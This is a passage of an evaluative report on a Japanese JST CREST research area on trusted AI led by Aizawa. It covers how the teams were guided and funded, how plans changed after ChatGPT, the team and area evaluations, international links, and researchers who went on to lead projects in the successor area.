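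Explanations can also be poor evidence, though they still have some use. In its 2026 survey for JST, CRDS points out that common tools for explaining deep networks give only approximations, and that someone could use one to make an unfair system look fair.

Her argument is least convincing when someone needs reasons for what an AI did. CRDS calls unexplained AI a major obstacle to finding the cause of an accident and who is responsible, and a good safety record does not remove that obstacle. The survey also shows that the need varies with the use. Courts need to know the system's grounds and have an accurate account of how it reached its result. For medical diagnosis, CRDS stresses accuracy, clarity and a system that withholds judgement when it is unsure. Mori's work on showing doctors where an AI is uncertain partly meets that need without a full explanation. The same display would be little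 help to someone refused a bank loan, because it would give them no reason to contest.

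## How the teams were guided and evaluated

Aizawa and the advisors followed the twelve teams through area meetings, site visits, interviews and a mid-term evaluation of each team. The area had no stage gate, so they influenced the teams mainly through the yearly research plan and a small amount of extra money.

### The yearly cycle

All the teams meet in May and November. After the November meeting, Aizawa interviews each leader and passes on comments, and the leader revises the next year's plan to reflect them. In the self-assessment for JST, Aizawa writes that the pandemic forced the early meetings online. They became hybrid in 2022 and have been residential since 2023, with most of the main participants attending in person.

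The site visits stayed online to suit the advisors' schedules, and about two-thirds or more of the advisors joined each one. In their report for JST, the outside evaluators asked the area's managers to weigh this attendance against the benefits of going in person. Those benefits vary by team. Advisors can judge the endoscopic surgery robots that Mori's team builds much better in the laboratory than on a screen, but they can review Sugiyama's work on the mathematics of machine learning almost as well by video call.

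Aizawa also sends the advisors and other participants a questionnaire around each area meeting and uses the answers to plan the next one. In November 2023, some advisors asked for a shared definition of trusted AI and said that they were asking most of the questions while younger researchers asked few. Aizawa responded by replacing the leaders' progress talks with poster sessions, where leaders explain their work face to face. The outside evaluators praised this use of questionnaires, though Aizawa doesn't report whether younger researchers began to speak up.

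### Extra money

Aizawa allocated nearly all the money when the panel selected the teams. She kept a reserve of ¥15.92 million, less than half a percent of the teams' combined budget. CREST granted another ¥111.2 million, about seven times the reserve, through budget reviews over four years, for which she ranked the teams' requests.

Aizawa describes these increases as a major incentive for the teams, and the outside evaluators also thought she had used the budget to motivate them. But most of the money probably went to one team. Ito's budget exceeds the original ceiling of ¥300 million by ¥87 million, while the other seven teams above the ceiling exceed it by a combined ¥59 million. Ito's team runs trials in several countries, so it may well have needed more. Aizawa doesn't explain how she ranked the requests, though, and an incentive works better when teams know how to qualify for the money.

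The small reserve also made the area slower to respond, though it left little money unused. A team with an urgent need could wait months for the next review.

### Changing plans after ChatGPT

After ChatGPT appeared, Aizawa asked the teams to check their plans every year against the latest developments in AI, and encouraged those most affected to change course. Inui's and Kashima's teams made two of the clearest changes.

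Inui had set out to build AI that explains its judgements in language, as a person would. Large language models already produce fluent explanations, but these may not describe how the models reached their answers. For example, a model could recall the answer to a sum from its training data and then describe a calculation it never performed. Inui's team therefore began to study whether a model's explanations are faithful to its internal reasoning.

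A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers. In the team's 2024 annual report for JST, Inui says the team found that models store numerical facts, such as a person's year of birth, in a small, identifiable part of this representation and use that part when they reason. Researchers who know where a fact is stored can check whether the model used it when its explanation cites it. This is a promising start, but such facts are much simpler than the grounds for a medical or legal judgement.

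Kashima's team works on human computation, which divides a task among many people and combines their answers. For instance, volunteers might each label a few hundred photographs, with a vote to settle disagreements. In the 2024 annual report for JST, Kashima writes that language models can now take over many of the roles people had, so the team is redesigning human computation around the models.

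Combining the answers is harder when some come from AI. A vote among people works well when they make different mistakes. A language model can answer far more questions than any person, and its abilities are very uneven, so it may repeat the same kind of mistake across thousands of photographs. The team ran simulations to find out what matters in combining answers from people and AI. It also surveyed human-like cognitive biases in language models and tested whether remedies that work on people also work on the models.

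Kashima also added a new topic, the safety of language models. The team developed a general method for making models less toxic, and ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for 2025. The work is useful, though Kashima does not explain what part human computation plays in it.

The outside evaluators praised the speed of these changes. They credited the area's leadership with directing some teams to adopt generative AI and others to take on harder problems. It is hard to tell how much of this was Aizawa's doing, since a team of language researchers would surely have turned to ChatGPT without prompting. She did at least approve plans that differed from the ones the panel had chosen. This flexibility made the milestones less useful, since a milestone from 2020 is a poor test of a project that has since changed direction. Neither Aizawa nor the evaluators say whether the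 panel set new ones.

### The 2023 evaluations of teams

Aizawa and the twelve advisors evaluated the first cohort over three days in October 2023. JST published written comments but no grades. All five verdicts were favourable, including the one on Goto's music recommender. The table lists one strength and one demand for each of the other four teams.

| Team | Strength | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Ito | Field trials of software agents that help people reach agreement, notably in Afghanistan | Plan the trials systematically, to test the system more efficiently |
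| Inui | New algorithms that combine theoretical linguistics with deep learning | Connect the work on reasoning with the work on communicating explanations |
| Echizen | A patented method for detecting fake faces, which Japanese companies pay to use | Improve cooperation between the team's groups while putting the technology into use |
| Mori | Solid research on medical images, and trials of robots for surgery and delicate manipulation | Pursue what sets the work apart from existing image analysis and surgical robots |

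The panel both praised and criticized Ito's team for the same work. When American forces left Kabul in August 2021, the team and a partner company kept an online discussion system running for people in Afghanistan. They hid users' names for safety and passed information to UN-Habitat, the United Nations agency for human settlements. The team has also run four experiments in Indonesia and Afghanistan, with 20 to 200 people in each. In a case study, prejudice and anxiety between ethnic groups fell when a software agent guided the discussion and rose when it did not.

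This result is encouraging, and the Afghan work attracted attention abroad. But a case study can't establish whether the effect would hold for other groups or subjects, or how long it would last. A planned series of trials could, so the panel's demand is sensible.

The panel also asked Inui, Echizen and Mori to improve cooperation between the groups within their own teams, so cooperation was weak inside some teams as well as between teams.

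No outsiders took part in the mid-term evaluation. Under JST's rules, the supervisor evaluates teams with the advisors' help, and JST appoints outside experts only if needed. One practical advantage is that Aizawa's panel had the power to adjust plans and funding, which is the purpose of a mid-term evaluation. Another is that its members had followed the teams for three years, so they could notice problems that a visitor might miss in a single presentation.

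The panel's members had selected and advised the teams they were evaluating, so a harsh verdict would have reflected badly on them too. Their demands suggest that they were willing to criticise, but these were all about improving the research, not about whether a team should continue. The panel also had no medical specialist, which mattered when it evaluated Mori's surgical robots. The rules would have allowed JST to bring in a surgeon.

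To limit bias, JST's rules exclude evaluators who belong to the researcher's department, collaborate closely with the researcher or compete directly with them. The rules also give the researcher a chance to respond. Yamada works in Aizawa's division at NII, so Aizawa would probably have had to withdraw when the panel evaluated the second cohort. For the first cohort, JST lists all thirteen members as evaluators and doesn't record whether anyone withdrew from a particular case.

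### Building a community

One of the area's aims was to create a new research community around trusted AI. The teams took turns teaching one another the basics of their subjects in twelve seminars, which were also open to researchers from the sister PRESTO area. Early speakers covered democratic decision-making, the ethics of information and the neuroscience of music.

Aizawa's figures add up to 431 attendances, an average of 36 per seminar. PRESTO researchers account for 33 of these, or about 8%, and two of the seminars had none. Attendance also fell for the newest teams, from an average of 44 people at the second cohort's four seminars to 21 at the third cohort's three. The outside evaluators called the seminars a good initiative. The seminars probably helped members of the CREST teams understand one another's work, but they did little to connect the two areas.

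The grants for young researchers are better evidence of success. Members of the area won 47 AIP Challenge grants between 2021 and 2024, more than any other area in the AIP Network Lab and roughly one a year for each team. Readers cannot tell from this total how many people applied, and a large area has more young members who can apply. Aizawa adds that many young researchers were promoted while working in the area, but she gives no figure.

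Aizawa also worked with other research areas to build links abroad. They held a workshop every year from 2021 to 2024 with ERCIM, a European consortium of institutes for computing and mathematics. The first was online, and the others were in France, Kyoto and Budapest. In 2022 Aizawa, the advisor Moriai and three researchers from the area joined computer scientists and humanities scholars at a three-day meeting near Paris on how people and AI might live together.

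The search for American partners was less successful. Aizawa began exploring cooperation with the US National Science Foundation in June 2023, and two researchers from the area attended an event for American AI institutes at Carnegie Mellon University in 2024. She then concluded that suitable partners would be hard to find. In early 2025 she was considering CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that had shown interest in working with JST. The French joint call had not produced a project either, so the area's efforts abroad had led mainly to meetings. Even so, the outside evaluators thought the workshops had contributed greatly to international networks. They suggested that the area organise workshops at major conferences and work with large American technology companies.

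### The outside evaluation of the area

JST appointed outside experts to evaluate the area as a whole, and they rated it *sugurete iru* ("excellent" or "superior"). The rating is clearly favourable, but it is difficult to know whether a higher one was possible, because JST's published extract of the rules for evaluating areas sets out criteria but no rating scale.

The evaluators listed these results:

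| Output | International | Domestic |
|---|---|---|
| Refereed papers | 530 | 46 |
| Invited talks | 103 | 196 |
| Patent applications | 2 | 4 |

They also counted 128 awards, 151 workshops, and 456 media reports and press releases. Nearly all the teams had published software or data. These numbers support the evaluators' view that the area was productive, but don't show whether it was unusually productive, because there are no figures for similar areas to compare them with.

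The teams also contributed very unequally to the totals. Echizen's team had 204 media reports and Goto's had 228, together about 95% of the area's total. Deepfakes and music are easy subjects for journalists to cover, so media counts are a poor guide to the quality of the other ten teams. They do suggest that the area's public reputation depends heavily on Echizen's and Goto's teams.

The outside evaluators were more independent than the panel, but under JST's rules they worked partly from the supervisor's report on the team evaluations. Some of their figures, such as those for Echizen's publicity, also match the ones in Aizawa's self-assessment. Their view of the teams' research is therefore not fully independent of the panel's. Their comments on management are more useful, because they identified weaknesses in an area they otherwise admired.

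The main weakness was cooperation between teams, which the evaluators called important to CREST's purpose. Aizawa had organised seminars and group discussions, but in the self-assessment she names no joint project or paper by any two teams. The evaluators were probably right to want more than discussion. They also asked for the area's plans to keep changing with the technology, even late in the projects.

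### Aizawa's own lessons

At the end of the self-assessment, Aizawa writes that Japan does not currently lead the world in AI. She thinks it should first train people who are strong in basic research and can compete internationally, and that funders should not demand quick results. This is compatible with asking teams to revise their plans every year, because a team that changes its methods quickly may still need years of secure funding to learn whether they work.

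Aizawa also argues that AI now raises too many problems for any single research area to cover. When the ministry sets new strategic objectives, she wants it to pay more attention to the balance between areas and find better ways for them to cooperate. Her experience supports this, since joint events with other areas led to international meetings that would have been difficult to organise alone. The low PRESTO attendance suggests that opening an event to another area is not enough to bring in its researchers.

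In February 2025, the mid-term evaluation of the third cohort and the final evaluations of the first two were still to come. Aizawa expected the question of how to include users in assessing early trials to become more pressing in these evaluations. Under JST's rules, the supervisor and advisors also conduct the final evaluations, which cover whether each team met its goals and how it affected science and society.

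### People who moved to the next area

In 2025 JST opened a CREST area on how people and AI can live and work together, under Kiyoshi Izumi of the University of Tokyo. In JST's *2025 年度 戦略的創造研究推進事業（CREST）新規採択課題・総括総評* (2025), Izumi reports that the first call drew 79 applications, of which the panel chose six. Three of the six leaders had been senior members of teams in Aizawa's area, as the project list in JST's *Symbiotic AI Interdisciplinary System* and the earlier team records show:

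- Kazutoshi Sasahara, from Echizen's team, is designing AI that builds trust between people and helps society resist fake news.
- Kazunori Terada, from Yamada's team, is developing AI that infers what people think and feel, to help them reach decisions that benefit everyone involved.
- Daisuke Bekki, from Inui's team, is using formal linguistics and logic to check the reasoning of language models.

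Bekki's project continues the earlier work most directly. Inui's team had been combining neural networks with a system that translates sentences into logic and proves what follows from them. In *The Nexus of Human-LLM Interaction*, Bekki describes using such a system to verify a language model's output and to reward the model for sound reasoning during training. Linguists can inspect each step of the logical system, which they cannot do with the language model. The project runs until March 2031, three years after Aizawa's area closes.

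These appointments are good evidence that the area trained people who could lead their own large projects. They also reflect how small the field is. JST lists Ito, who leads a team under Aizawa, and Murakami, who advises her, among Izumi's ten advisors.

Two of the new projects include pairs of researchers who had already worked together on the same team. Echizen is now a collaborator on Sasahara's project. Terada's collaborators include Hirokazu Kumazaki, a medical researcher who, according to Yamada's 2024 annual report for JST, was also a senior member of Yamada's team. Izumi plans two more calls, for fiscal 2026 and 2027, and has invited proposals that build on work in other research areas.
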